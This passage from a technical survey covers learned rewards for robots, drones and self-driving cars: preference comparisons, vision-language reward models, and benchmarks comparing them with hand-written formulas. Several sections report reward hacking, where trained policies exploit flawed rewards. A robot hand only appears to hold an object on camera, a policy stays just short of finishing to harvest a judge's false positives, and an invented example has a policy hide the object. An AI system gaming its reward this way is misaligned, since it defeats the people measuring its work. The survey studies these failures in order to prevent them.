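
| Reward used in training | Score under the formula |
|---|---|
| The formula itself | 432.4 ± 190.8 |
| Standard preference method | 238.9 ± 157.5 |
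| … plus uncertainty in the predictions | 281.0 ± 187.4 |
| … plus the exploration bonus | 153.9 ± 174.2 |
| … plus resetting (full REC) | 382.4 ± 80.8 |

REC reached 88% of the formula's score and the standard method 55%. REC is probably the better of the two preference methods, but with three runs and spreads this wide, that is not certain. How much each part of REC contributes is even less clear. Merk and colleagues credit the exploration bonus with one of the largest gains, but on the drone the score fell by almost half when they added it and recovered only with resetting.

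The experiment used the formula both to label the comparisons and to score the policy, so it measures how much of a known formula a model can recover from 1,000 comparisons. The scores can't show that preferences make a better reward than the formula, because even a score above 432.4 would have meant only that the policy was better at earning the formula's reward.

In a separate run, a human annotator gave 1,000 usable answers to 1,064 questions. Labeling and training together took 4 hours and 43 minutes. The 2017 contractors took three to five seconds per pair. At that rate, answering would have taken about an hour to an hour and a half, so the annotator may have spent most of the time waiting.

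Policies trained with the formula, the standard preference method, REC with the formula's labels and REC with human labels all flew continuous powerloops on a real 220-gram drone without further training. The team then taught the drone a vertical figure eight from human choices alone, using the same settings. This is the study's best evidence that comparisons are useful in practice, because a new maneuver would otherwise need a new formula.

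### Why the formula and the annotator disagreed

In the human run, after excluding 76 ties, the formula gave the higher score to the clip the annotator chose in 561 of 924 pairs (60.7%). That is well above chance, but the formula and the annotator disagreed on the other 363 pairs.

The annotator had written the formula, so the disagreement can't come from misunderstanding the task. Merk and colleagues attribute it to the formula, which scores one instant at a time, while a viewer judges the smoothness, timing and look of a whole maneuver.

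This is probably part of the explanation, but people disagree with each other and with their own earlier answers, so 100% is the wrong standard. In the automated search for Gran Turismo rewards, human raters agreed with one another on 79% of pairs. Nobody measured agreement between raters for the powerloop. The team also picked some pairs because the five networks disagreed about them. Such pairs are likely to be closer than average, so agreement on randomly chosen flights might be higher.

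With only one annotator, the comparisons also can't show whether the formula has a general weakness or just doesn't match that person's taste. A more direct test would show independent viewers real flights by the formula-trained and human-trained policies, without telling them which is which.

### What a viewer cannot see

Some of the disagreement may come from the limits of what viewers can see. Merk and colleagues note that annotators can judge the shape of a flight but not its energy use or rotation rates, and that their judgment depends on the camera's position. A viewer facing the loop would barely see 10 cm of drift toward the camera, yet the formula penalizes it heavily.

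Motor load is even harder to judge from video, because two flights can look identical even if the motor commands fluctuate rapidly in only one of them. The formula's third term penalizes these fluctuations, which can overheat the motors or drain the battery on a real robot. A model trained on human choices has no basis for penalizing them, however many clips people compare. Camera angles can also make a failure look like a success, as with a robot hand that only appeared to be holding an object.

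The obvious remedy is to use a formula to penalize energy, force and motor commands, which sensors measure well, and a learned reward for style. Someone then has to choose the relative weight of the two. Merk and colleagues suggest showing annotators several camera angles or adding information about the controls to the video.

*Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) combines a learned human reward with a task reward. Annotators tag the reason for their choice, such as safety, smoothness or predictability, and the reward model learns to predict both the choice and the reason. The tags could help an engineer notice that people are rewarding smoothness when the purpose of the comparison was safety, but they can't add information about things the annotator never saw.

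### Using comparisons to tune a formula

Comparisons can also improve a hand-written reward without replacing it. The *Trajectory Alignment Coefficient* measures how well a reward's ranking of rollouts matches a person's. Leaving ties aside, it is

(agreements − disagreements) / (number of pairs)

so 1 means that the reward and the person always agree, and −1 that they never do. The powerloop formula would get about 0.21 on its annotator's choices. The automated Gran Turismo search used the same measure to discard candidate rewards before training.

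Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, tested whether the coefficient helps people design rewards. They asked 11 reinforcement learning practitioners to set the eight weights of a reward for Lunar Lander, a simulated spacecraft that should land between two flags. One of the researchers had compared 148 pairs of landings, and each participant saw 15 of these pairs. All participants could see the return that their current weights gave each landing, and six also saw the coefficient, updated after every change. Participants didn't train policies during the session, so they got immediate feedback on each change of weights.

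The researchers then trained policies on the final weights. Policies from participants who saw the coefficient landed on the pad 63% of the time on average, compared with 20% for those from participants who didn't. The participants who saw it also reported a 30% lower mental workload. The difference in landings was statistically significant, but the groups were very small. Among the five people without the coefficient, the average landing rate and its standard error were both 0.20, which is consistent with one reward that worked almost every time and four that almost never did. It is still striking that one summary number might help so much, since participants without it could have counted the agreements themselves.

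Tuning still took a lot of work. Participants changed the weights 44 times on average with the coefficient and 50 times without it. Muslimani and colleagues therefore had a computer find the weights, using a smooth version of the coefficient called *Soft-TAC*. For each pair, Soft-TAC computes tanh(α × the difference in return), where α controls the sensitivity, and counts the result as positive if the reward agrees with the person and negative if it doesn't.

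Soft-TAC differs from the usual Bradley–Terry loss mainly on pairs where the learned reward strongly favors the rejected clip. If the rejected clip's total reward is 5 higher than the chosen clip's, the gradient of the usual loss with respect to this difference is at 99% of its maximum size, while the gradient of Soft-TAC with α = 1 is close to zero. This makes Soft-TAC resistant to careless labels, but it can also learn almost nothing from a correct label when the current weights strongly favor the wrong clip.

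With reward weights learned from the 148 Lunar Lander comparisons, agents landed successfully 70% of the time using Soft-TAC and 50% using the usual loss, a difference that could be due to chance. With the benchmark's hand-written weights, they landed successfully 100% of the time.

The gap was also large on two simulated robots, where neural networks learned the whole reward from thousands of comparisons per annotator. On Hopper, policies trained on the Soft-TAC reward earned a return of 1,011 under the benchmark's formula, while policies trained on that formula earned 2,540. With 700 comparisons, Christiano and colleagues came much closer to the returns of policies trained on their formulas. A likely reason is that they kept asking people about the current policy's behavior, while the networks in the two-robot experiment learned from a fixed set of old ratings converted into comparisons.

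### Driving styles in Gran Turismo

Muslimani and colleagues then learned weights for three driving styles in Gran Turismo 7. The reward terms already existed, and the comparisons set only one or two weights per style. For the fast style, the researchers compared 56 recorded drives in 1,429 pairs and always marked the drive with the shorter lap time as better. For the aggressive and timid styles, they used 118 pairs from 79 races, judged by signs such as collisions, overtaking attempts and leaving the track.

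| Style | Weight | Default | Usual loss | Soft-TAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | Progress | 1.0 | 0.5 | 7.0 |
| Aggressive | Overtaking | 0.5 | 1.4 | 2.7 |
| Aggressive | Collision penalty | 0.5 | near 0 | near 0 |
| Timid | Overtaking | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Timid | Collision penalty | 0.5 | 0.8 | 2.4 |

They trained new policies on these rewards and tested them with 552 different cars. The fast policy's best laps averaged 270.7 seconds, compared with 276.0 for the default reward and 277.7 for the usual loss. It also left far fewer laps unfinished. Under the usual loss, a few pairs that the reward could not fit had affected the weights so strongly that they canceled out the other pairs and left the progress weight too low.

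The aggressive policy left the track and hit other cars more often than the default one, but it did not finish in a significantly better position. Like Abbeel and Ng's "nasty" driver, it had a reward that matched its examples, including the bad parts. The timid policy had fewer collisions, overtook less, and finished further back.

These results show that about a hundred comparisons can be enough to move a good formula toward a chosen style. They provide little evidence about whether comparisons can capture human taste, because the speed labels came from a stopwatch and the style labels from a list of indicators. The method also relied on experts to supply the right terms beforehand. An engineer could have searched for a single progress weight by hand, but would have needed a training run for each value.

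### Comparing drives that never happened

Comparing clips requires running a policy to produce them, including clips of bad driving, which is expensive and dangerous on a real highway. Clips are also a poor way to set a crash penalty. People will nearly always pick the clip without the crash, so their choices show that crashing is worse but not how much extra progress would justify a small increase in risk. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the size of the learned penalty would depend largely on when training stopped.

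Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill (2026), in *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling*, propose comparing imaginary rollouts described only by their totals. A question might set a drive with a high average speed and several dangerously short gaps against a slower drive with none. (This example is invented.) Their method, EARS, has two stages:

- Two copies of a language model, one playing a stakeholder and the other a facilitator, discuss the task and agree on a small set of measurable features. They write each feature as program code and estimate its likely range.
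- The system picks random totals within those ranges and asks for comparisons. The two drives in a pair differ in at most two features, which should make the choice easier. After each answer, the system looks for the pair on which the remaining plausible weights disagree most.

In the highway task, a controller steers a fleet of autonomous cars through simulated traffic. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried to recover two known rewards. One depends only on the average speed of all vehicles, and the other also includes safe distances and gentle acceleration. They gave a language model a written description of each reward. In one condition the model answered EARS's comparisons, and in the other it wrote the reward code directly. The table shows the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient between each resulting reward and the known one.

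| Known reward | Description | Direct writing | EARS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed only | realistic | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| Speed only | very detailed | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| Speed and safety | realistic | 0.27 | about 0 |
| Speed and safety | very detailed | 0.17 | 0.20 |

Both approaches handled speed well but failed when safety was added to the trade-off. EARS did much better on the reward that included safety when the labels came from the known reward, which suggests that the language model's answers were the weak point. But the known reward can't score an imaginary drive directly, so the researchers had to fit a substitute. They fitted it to the same recorded drives they used for the evaluation, so this result is probably too favorable.

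No person answered the questions, and no policy was trained on the resulting rewards. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues acknowledge that people may struggle to compare physically impossible drives. A high coefficient also wouldn't guarantee good driving, as the automated Gran Turismo search showed. EARS is a promising way to ask about trade-offs, but it still needs to be tested with people who would be affected by the answers.

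### Takeovers, brain signals and emotions

*Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) observes that the question in driving is often which of several feasible paths is most appropriate. Answering thousands of such questions is tedious, so some systems use a vision-language model to generate the comparisons. Others look for signals that people already give.

*Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions* (Cai, Peng and Zhou, 2025) infers comparisons from a person's takeovers of a simulated car instead of asking for them. The person sees the car's predicted path for the next second and takes over with a gamepad if it leads to a crash. The system records that the person's action was better than the policy's, both at that moment and at the next four predicted positions. It trains the policy directly on these comparisons and on the person's driving, without a separate reward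 model.

After 10,000 steps and 12 minutes, the policy completed 76% of test drives. The best other method reached 46% with as many steps and more human driving. Extending the comparison beyond four positions made the results worse, because a correction that is right now may be wrong half a second later. Cai and colleagues assume that the person always knows the right action, and all their tests were in simulation. As with example-based control, the engineer has no reward to inspect or reuse.

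An emergency stop carries less information than a takeover. Baur, Metz and colleagues (2026) point out in *MAVRL* that a stop marks behavior as unacceptable without indicating what would have been better. Demonstrations show good behavior but cover little beyond what the expert did. *MAVRL* fits one reward to comparisons, demonstrations, ratings and stops. On simulated benchmarks, this reward did better than rewards learned from a single kind of feedback.

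Brain activity is a more speculative source. In *Neuro-Cognitive Reward Modeling for Human-Centered Autonomous Vehicle Control*, Zhuang, Chang and colleagues (2026) recorded electrical signals from the scalps of 20 people in a driving simulator. When the car ahead braked suddenly, the signals peaked 300 to 500 milliseconds later. They trained a network to predict from the road images whether a strong peak would occur, and its predictions were 82% accurate. They then subtracted the network's output from a hand-written reward. The policy therefore needs no brain recordings while it trains or drives.

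They also trained a preference reward model on 2,000 comparisons by three people, which took about 10 hours, or 18 seconds per comparison. The scores are averages over five training runs:

| Reward | Driving score, emergency braking | Driving score, left turn |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-written only | 16 ± 19 | 45 ± 19 |
| With human comparisons | 66 ± 39 | 49 ± 28 |
| With predicted brain response | 79 ± 31 | 57 ± 10 |

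Both human signals helped a lot with braking, but the difference between them is small compared with the spread in results. The brain-signal network may have learned only to detect a hazard ahead, which an engineer could program without brain recordings. Zhuang and colleagues did not compare the network with a hand-written hazard detector. They also excluded 12 of their 32 volunteers because of motion sickness or lack of engagement. The network works only for the kind of scene it was trained on.

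Driving formulas measure comfort poorly, and passengers' emotions could be a better guide. *Preference-Adaptive Control in Autonomous Driving* (2026) treats whichever of two trips has the higher average emotion score as the preferred one, and uses such pairs to adjust the weights of three driving costs. Passengers therefore don't have to remember and compare whole trips. So far, though, the emotion scores come from simulated passengers, and a real passenger's mood may depend more on something unrelated to the driving, such as a phone call.

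## Using a pretrained general reward model

The learned rewards described so far need images, demonstrations or comparisons for each task. A general reward model is meant to remove that need. It is a single vision-language model, trained on recordings of many robots and tasks, that takes a written instruction and a video and outputs a score. For a new task, the engineer only has to write an instruction such as "pull the drawer out".

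### Frozen or fine-tuned, frame or episode, success or progress

The option that takes the fewest resources is to use an existing vision-language model without further training. In TOPReward, for example, the reward is the probability the model assigns to the answer "true" when prompted about whether the task is complete. Zhang, Wu and colleagues warn that scores from these frozen models are not calibrated measures of progress, so engineers often have to rescale or threshold them first. Engineers can instead fine-tune the model on robot videos with known scores.

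A reward model can score a whole attempt once, at the end, or score every frame. A single score at the end takes the whole attempt into account but gives the policy a sparse reward. Scoring every frame gives a dense reward, but the model has to score unfinished attempts and run far more often.

The score can also be a yes-or-no verdict or an estimate of progress. If the model scores progress at every frame, the engineer still has to decide how to turn those scores into a reward. Suppose a rollout lasts at most 100 steps and ends early on success. One robot reaches a progress score of 0.9 after 20 steps and then stalls. Another makes steady progress and finishes at step 50. If the reward at each step is the score itself, the stalled robot collects about 81 and the successful one about 26. If the reward is the change in the score, the stalled robot collects 0.9 and the successful one collects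 1.

Some reward models only predict which of two moments is closer to the goal. If such a model gives +1 for each improvement, it must also reliably give −1 for each setback. Otherwise a robot could collect reward by repeatedly picking up and dropping the same object, much as the simulated bicycle did by riding in circles.

### RoboReward: making failures out of successes

Public collections of robot videos mostly show successful demonstrations, so a model trained on them has few failures to learn from. In *RoboReward*, Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues made examples of failure from the successful videos in two ways.

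*Relabeling* keeps the video and changes the instruction. If a robot puts a pepper in a pot on the stove, the same video shows partial progress on "place pepper in the shelf" and no success at all on "clean the pot on the stove". *Clipping* keeps the instruction and cuts the video short. GPT-5 mini planned the false instructions and checked the resulting examples against a rubric:

| Score | Final state |
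|---|---|
| 1 | No change relevant to the goal |
| 2 | A small but insufficient change |
| 3 | Good progress, but a major requirement or several requirements unmet |
| 4 | One minor requirement unmet |
| 5 | All requirements met |

Lee and colleagues added real successes and failures from RoboArena, a project in which people score robot policies on many tasks. They fine-tuned the 4-billion- and 8-billion-parameter versions of the open model Qwen3-VL on the combined set of about 45,000 examples.

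They then tested 22 models on 2,831 other examples, whose labels a person had checked. The table shows the average distance between the model's score and the label for some of these models, so lower is better.

| Model | Error, all datasets | Error, RoboArena only |
|---|---|---|
| RoboReward 8B | 0.67 | 0.77 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.69 | 0.86 |
| GPT-5 | 0.81 | 1.03 |
| RoboReward 4B | 0.85 | 0.81 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.85 | 1.23 |
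| Qwen3-VL 8B, not fine-tuned | 0.89 | 0.85 |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 0.91 | 1.00 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 3B | 1.61 | 1.44 |

If all five scores were equally common, a model that always output 3 would have an error of 1.2. Four of the 22 models had a higher error.

The overall ranking probably overstates how good the top two models are. It averages over 23 datasets, and in 22 of them the failures come from the same relabeling and clipping that produced RoboReward's training data. GPT-5 mini helped make and check those labels. RoboArena is a more independent test because people scored real attempts. RoboReward 8B still ranks first there, but its lead over the untuned Qwen3-VL 8B is small, and GPT-5 mini falls to fifth.

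Removing the artificial failures from the training data raised the 4B model's overall error from 0.85 to 1.45 but left its RoboArena error almost unchanged. Lee and colleagues conclude that RoboArena, which uses only one type of robot, is too narrow to teach a general model about failure. The result could also mean that artificial failures mainly help a model recognize other artificial failures.

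### Does a more accurate reward train a better policy?

Lee and colleagues chose the five-point scale after the simulated experiment mentioned earlier, in which policies trained with learned progress scores did much better than those trained with learned success verdicts. Five-level scores worked about as well as continuous ones.

The problem was the learned verdicts rather than the use of a binary reward, since the true reward in this experiment was also binary. This is likely because a mistaken verdict turns a reward of 0 into 1, while a progress score that is one level off still separates good attempts from bad ones fairly well.

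They also compared reward models of different accuracy, mostly copies of one model saved at different points in its training. The models' accuracy on held-out videos correlated at 0.83 with the performance of the policies trained on them. This is encouraging, because testing a reward model on videos takes much less work than training a policy. But the result comes from closely related models in a simulator, so it is weaker evidence about choosing between models of different designs.

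On a real robot arm, Lee and colleagues started from a policy that rarely succeeded and trained it with three different rewards. In one condition, a person gave 1 for each success and 0 otherwise. The other two each used a different model's score at the end of each attempt. Neither model had been trained on these tasks.

| Reward | Move a toy monkey onto a towel | Open a drawer |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 5% | 10% |
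| Human | 75% | 90% |
| RoboReward 8B | 50% | 80% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |

Each figure comes from 20 trials, so the difference between 80% and 90% is only two trials. Still, the robot clearly learned both tasks with RoboReward, without any new labels. Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, which Google DeepMind trained specifically to understand robot tasks, hardly helped with the monkey task.

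The reward model made basic errors. It gave a score of 5 to an attempt in which the drawer stayed closed and a 2 to one in which the drawer opened. It also gave a 5 when the gripper was still holding the monkey above the towel. When Lee and colleagues asked it to describe the video of the closed drawer, it identified the objects correctly but described a grasp and a pull that the video did not clearly show.

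### Robometer: learning from failures without scores

Robometer, the model used in *CriticHack*, makes better use of real failures. It is hard to say how much progress a robot has made at each moment of a failed attempt, but it is easy to say that the attempt was worse than a success. Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *ROBOMETER*, therefore trained their model on three kinds of prediction at once. (This is a different Liang from the author of the survey.) The total loss is

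L = L_progress + L_preference + L_success

- **Progress.** For frame t of a successful video with T frames, the target is t/T. The model spreads its prediction over ten levels from 0 to 1, and the average is its progress score.
- **Preference.** The model sees two videos and predicts which one carries out the instruction better. The worse video can be a real failure, a video of a different task, or a success with part of it played backward.
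- **Success.** The target is 1 at the final frame of a successful video and 0 before it.

Each video in a pair has the same number of frames, so the model can't use length as a clue. The training data include over a million recordings from 21 types of robot, along with videos of people.

Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues then tested the model on 976 recordings, made at three institutions, that were not in its training data. They measured how closely the scores rise with time in successful videos, and how well the final scores rank failed, partly successful and successful attempts at the same task. The ranking measure, *Kendall's τ*, counts agreements and disagreements in the same way as the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient.

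| Training | Correlation with time | Ranking of attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Progress only | 0.93 | 0.31 |
| Progress and preferences | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| Progress, preferences and real failures | 0.94 | 0.64 |

The correlation with time hardly changed, while the ranking score doubled. A model that only tracked elapsed time would get a perfect correlation, so that measure is a poor test of whether a model recognizes failure. Without ties, a ranking score of 0.64 means that the model orders about 82% of pairs correctly. RoboReward's 4B model scored 0.50 and its 8B model 0.47, the reverse of their order on RoboReward's own benchmark. Robometer scored 0.55 when trained only on RoboReward's data, so much of its advantage came from its larger dataset.

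On a real arm, Robometer's reward raised a policy's success rate from 20% to 85% in at most 45 minutes, compared with 55% for RoboReward 4B. On a two-stage task, Robometer raised the success rate from 20% to 70%, while RoboReward did not improve it. Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues explain that RoboReward often gave its highest score for the wrong task, such as picking up the wrong object. That score ended the attempt early and reinforced the mistake.

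With 20 trials per result, the difference between 85% and 55% could be partly luck, but the two-stage result is harder to explain that way. The comparison also put RoboReward at a disadvantage, because its developers designed it to grade finished attempts and here it had to detect when an attempt was finished. Robometer can make the same error too, since training on its scores made wrong-drawer failures more common in *CriticHack*.

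In the Robometer experiments, a person still had to reset the scene between attempts and could also have pressed a button after each success. In Lee and colleagues' experiment, a training run lasted 6,000 steps with at most 70 per attempt, so a person could have provided the reward with fewer than 100 judgments if most attempts ran to the limit. A general reward model saves more effort when the robot can reset the scene itself, or when one person supervises many robots.

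Engineers can also fine-tune Robometer into a specialized model. Fine-tuning it on a collection of 11,000 robot successes and failures raised its ranking score on that collection from 0.44 to 0.79. One GPU was enough, but fine-tuning requires the engineer to collect data again.

### Useful rewards and faithful measurements

Wu, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Large Reward Models*, tested several general rewards under the same training conditions. They fine-tuned three models, one to estimate progress, one to recognize completion, and one to compare two moments. They then used each model to improve a policy that already succeeded on about 56% of attempts at simulated tasks.

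| Reward | Success after training |
|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 55.6 ± 3.3% |
| RoboReward 8B | 53.4 ± 1.9% |
| Robometer 4B | 57.4 ± 1.2% |
| Qwen3-VL 8B, not fine-tuned, completion | 57.6 ± 2.5% |
| Wu and colleagues' comparison model | 56.6 ± 1.2% |
| Wu and colleagues' completion model | 57.0 ± 2.2% |
| Wu and colleagues' progress model | 58.9 ± 2.2% |
| Sum of their three models | 55.3 ± 1.9% |
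| The simulator's own reward | 60.7 ± 1.9% |

The progress model achieved about two thirds of the improvement from the simulator's own reward. But that improvement was only 5 points, and each result comes from a single trained policy, so the ranking is uncertain. On completion, the fine-tuned model did no better than the original Qwen3-VL.

The models take longer to run than a formula. Wu and colleagues' progress model takes 0.36 seconds per query, so they query it only every ten steps and reuse the score in between. A run of 768,000 steps then needs 76,800 queries, which take nearly eight hours if one GPU processes them one at a time. The comparison model writes out its reasoning and takes 7 seconds per query, so the same number of queries would take more than six days.

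These results measure what Zhang, Wu and colleagues call *downstream utility*, not *progress fidelity*, which is how accurately a score describes the state of the task. A faithful score can still lack utility if it is too sparse or noisy, or takes too much computation.

A score may also be useful for choosing data but not for step-by-step training. On real robots, Wu and colleagues used their progress model to select good attempts from 60 recordings per task, then trained the policy to imitate them. Success rose on all four tasks, by 12 to 80 percentage points. Selecting with the untuned Qwen3-VL helped on two tasks but lowered success at opening a drawer from 47% to 18%. Wu and colleagues report no comparison with randomly selected attempts, so some of the gain may come from having more data.

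### How they compare with formulas

Most of these experiments compare a general reward model with human labels, sparse rewards or other models. Comparisons with a well-tuned hand-written reward function are rare. The broadest is in *RoboStep* (Zhang, Yi and colleagues, 2026), which trained policies from scratch on 75 simulated tasks. The tasks come from Meta-World and ManiSkill, which mainly involve solid objects, and SoftGym, which has cloth, ropes and liquids.

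| Reward | Meta-World (50 tasks) | ManiSkill (19) | SoftGym (6) | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The benchmark's own | about 82% | 31% | 58% | 67% |
| Final success only | 8% | 3% | 37% | 9% |
| RoboReward | 9% | 6% | 7% | 8% |
| Robometer | 6% | 1% | 6% | 4% |
| Wu and colleagues' progress model | 6% | 2% | 23% | 7% |
| RoboStep | 54% | 40% | 38% | 49% |

Four of the five general reward models that Zhang, Yi and colleagues tried did no better overall than a sparse reward for success. The fifth, SOLE-R1, did slightly better, at 12%. A plausible explanation is that these policies started with no skills, while those in the real-robot experiments already succeeded occasionally. An untrained arm moves in ways that hardly resemble the videos the models learned from.

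Zhang, Yi and colleagues use the benchmarks' own rewards to show that the tasks are solvable, not as a comparison under matched conditions. The exact size of the gap is therefore uncertain, but it is too large to ignore. The benchmarks' rewards also use exact positions from the simulator, which a real robot would have to measure.

RoboStep combines formulas with a vision-language model. GPT-5.5 divides the task into steps and writes a reward formula for each one. A smaller model, Qwen3.5-9B, then checks camera images to confirm that each step is complete before the reward moves to the next. This resembles the hand-written stages in DrS. RoboStep beat the ManiSkill benchmark's own reward, but it had an advantage because GPT-5.5 could revise a reward up to five times if the policy did poorly.

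The visual check is most useful where a formula is hard to write. Replacing it with a rule based on simulator measurements raised average success from 49% to 59%, but lowered success on tasks with cloth, ropes and liquids.

Zhang, Yi and colleagues also deliberately added errors to the checks. When the check wrongly accepted 30% of unfinished steps, success fell from 94% to 22%. When it wrongly rejected 30% of finished steps, success fell only to 66%, because the robot could still pass the next check. An engineer who can adjust such a model should therefore make it strict.

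### What newer models still miss

Vision-language models have improved since Lee and colleagues' test, but they still have trouble detecting when a robot undoes its own progress. Liang, Lin and colleagues tested 27 models and model configurations on 1,117 videos of real robots. People had marked each time the robot completed or undid part of a task. The next table shows how often some of the models detected these rises and falls in progress, and how often the falls they reported were real.

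| Model | Rises detected | Falls detected | Reported falls that were real |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoboReward 4B | 26% | 4% | 21% |
| Robometer 4B | 87% | 26% | 18% |
| RynnValue 4B | 68% | 51% | 15% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, shown two images | 92% | 36% | 33% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, shown a sequence | 60% | 24% | 74% |

RynnValue, which estimates the seconds left until completion, detected half of the falls, but most of its detections were false alarms. When GPT-6.1 Sol was given the images in sequence, it was more reliable but missed three quarters of the falls. RoboReward's five levels are too coarse to register most changes.

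General-purpose models were fairly good at detecting a dropped object but much worse at detecting one in the wrong place. A drop looks like a setback in any task, while a wrong placement looks like progress unless the model compares the placement with the instruction. In one video, the robot knocked over the shelf it was supposed to put books on, and only five of nine models lowered their scores.

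Final scores were much more useful. When GPT-6.1 Sol saw the images in sequence, the attempt it scored highest was the most complete one at a task at least three quarters of the time, compared with less than half for random choice. RoboReward was also good at selecting successful attempts, although it missed nearly all the falls. These models are therefore better suited to grading finished attempts than to rewarding every step.

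None of the models could report that the camera view was inadequate. When no image showed the task, most models that compared two images still reported progress.

### Driving and flying

In driving, several systems use CLIP, a model that measures how well an image matches a text. *DriveMind* (2025) describes the calculation behind one of them, VLM-SR. With one desired description and one undesired description, the reward is

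R = exp(s₁/τ) / [exp(s₁/τ) + exp(s₂/τ)]

Here s₁ is the image's similarity to the desired description, s₂ is its similarity to the undesired one, and τ is a *temperature* that controls sensitivity. Suppose an image scores 0.28 for "the road is clear" and 0.24 for "the car has crashed". With τ = 0.01 the reward is 0.98, and with τ = 0.1 it is 0.60. The engineer does not have to write a formula but still has to choose the descriptions and a temperature.

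According to *DriveMind*, VLM-SR does poorly at continuous driving because a matching image doesn't mean the car's motion is physically feasible. VLM-RM measures how far a scene has shifted from a neutral description toward a desired one, but it can reward unsafe scenes that partly match the goal. LORD instead penalizes similarity to descriptions of danger, and VLM-RL combines positive and negative descriptions.

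An engineer can use the weights in a hand-written reward to estimate how many crashes it allows. A similarity score has no such weights, so the engineer would have to score recordings of safe and unsafe drives instead.

*DriveReward* (2026) is closer to the robot-arm models. It fine-tunes a vision-language model with one billion parameters to judge a car's planned path from a front camera image and a text prompt. The model writes out its reasoning before giving a score. Its training also includes a geometric task intended to help it recognize paths that leave the drivable area. But a front camera can't show a car approaching from behind.

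The baselines in *DriveVLM-RL* (2026) cover the right range for judging a pretrained general reward model. They include hand-written rewards, rewards written by language models, and five rewards based on vision-language models. The hand-written rewards range from only a −1 penalty for a collision to a weighted sum covering collisions, speed, lane position and smooth steering.

Flying seems to have no equivalent of RoboReward yet. Vision-language models control drones that follow spoken or written directions, but the reward usually comes from a formula. *FlightGPT* (2025) rewards its model for predicting a destination close to the true one, and gives no reward if the prediction is off by more than 80 meters. *AirNav* (2026) rewards a drone for approaching the next intermediate goal and facing the right way. Both add a small reward for output in the correct format.

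*Vision-and-Language Navigation for UAVs* (2026), a review, describes typical rewards as sparse, with a large reward for success and small penalties for lost time or collisions. Researchers are also exploring feedback from language models. When a simulator already knows the drone's position and destination, a distance formula takes less computation and is more exact than scoring a video with a model. A general reward model would be more useful for goals that no one has a good formula for, such as "film the cyclist smoothly".

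## Testing a learned reward before and during training

In 2017, OpenAI and DeepMind trained a robot hand with a reward learned from people's choices between video clips. The hand learned to move between the camera and an object so that it only appeared to be holding the object. The people judging the clips saw the scene from a single viewpoint, according to *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 26 cases of surprising machine behavior.

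The reward model may have predicted people's choices perfectly well, but the people were wrong about what they saw. More comparisons would not have helped, because the new clips would have had the same camera angle. OpenAI solved the problem by adding thick white lines to the picture, which made depth easier to judge. An engineer should therefore check the labels, for example by looking at some rollouts from a second camera or reading the gripper's sensors, before checking whether a reward model agrees with them.

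### The same failure with a machine judge

A vision-language model can make similar mistakes. Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues (2026), in *From Demonstrations to Rewards*, trained a simulated arm to pick up a nut and place it on a peg. At every step, they asked the open model Qwen3-VL whether the task was complete and used its yes-or-no answer as the reward. The predicted reward rose during training, but the policy never completed the task.

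The model often classified the task as complete while the arm was still picking up the nut. On clips cut from three successful demonstrations, it classified 5.3% of the unfinished attempts as complete, but only 0.6% of the finished ones. A policy trained on this reward could collect more of it by staying just short of finishing the task than by finishing it.

Gumbsch and colleagues fixed this by rewriting the question, without retraining the model:

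1. Cut each demonstration off at every time step, and label each clip as finished or unfinished.
2. Ask the model about every clip, using the current instruction.
3. Show a second vision-language model the error rates, a demonstration and five of the mistakes, and ask it for a better instruction.
4. Keep the new instruction if it gets a higher score, and repeat 100 times.

The score is the share of unfinished clips that the model rejects, plus 0.01 times the share of finished clips that it accepts. False positives therefore count a hundred times as much as missed successes. An instruction that makes the model answer no to every clip scores 1, higher than the 0.749 that the original instruction scores for placing a can. The search can get stuck on such an instruction, so Gumbsch and colleagues ran it ten times per task and kept the best result.

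| Task | Unfinished clips accepted, before → after | Finished clips accepted, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Pick and place a can | 26.1% → 0% | 100% → 68.8% |
| Place a nut on a peg | 5.3% → 0% | 0.6% → 14.9% |
| Fit a square nut | 1.4% → 0% | 33.3% → 6.7% |
| Pull a box with a stick | 0% → 0% | 0% → 41.3% |

The zeros are weaker evidence than they look because the search chose each instruction for its score on these same clips, and every unfinished clip is the start of a successful attempt. None of the unfinished clips shows the arm dropping the object or using the wrong object. Some instructions also depend on details of the simulator. For example, the one for pushing a mug under a coffee machine requires a small green dot near the spout.

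Even so, Gumbsch and colleagues trained better policies with the new instructions. On four simulated tasks, the new instructions raised success by up to 40% over the original wording. On a real arm that had to put a lid on a pot, the policy did about as well as one trained with a hand-written check of the gripper's position, and after about 100 attempts its success rate was 20% higher than with the original instruction. In these experiments the model judged each attempt only once, at the end, so a policy had far fewer chances to receive a false positive than with the step-by-step questions in the nut experiment. The nut result is therefore an extreme case.

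### Why a small average error can ruin a policy

*CriticHack*, by Luo and colleagues, cites a 2025 paper by Fluri and colleagues for the general result that a reward model with low prediction error can still lead to high *regret*. Regret is the gap in return, measured by the true reward, between the best possible policy and the policy that training produces.

A small invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose a robot hand has three behaviors, and a person trains and tests a reward model on rollouts from the starting policy:

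| Behavior | Share of starting rollouts | True reward | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grasps the object | 50% | 1 | 0.9 |
| Misses it | 49% | 0 | 0 |
| Hides it from the camera | 1% | 0 | 1 |

With a threshold of 0.5, the model classifies 99% of the starting rollouts correctly, and its scores correlate with the true reward at 0.976. But a policy that maximizes the learned reward hides the object every time and never grasps it. The model's average error is 0.06 on the starting rollouts and 1 on the final policy's rollouts.

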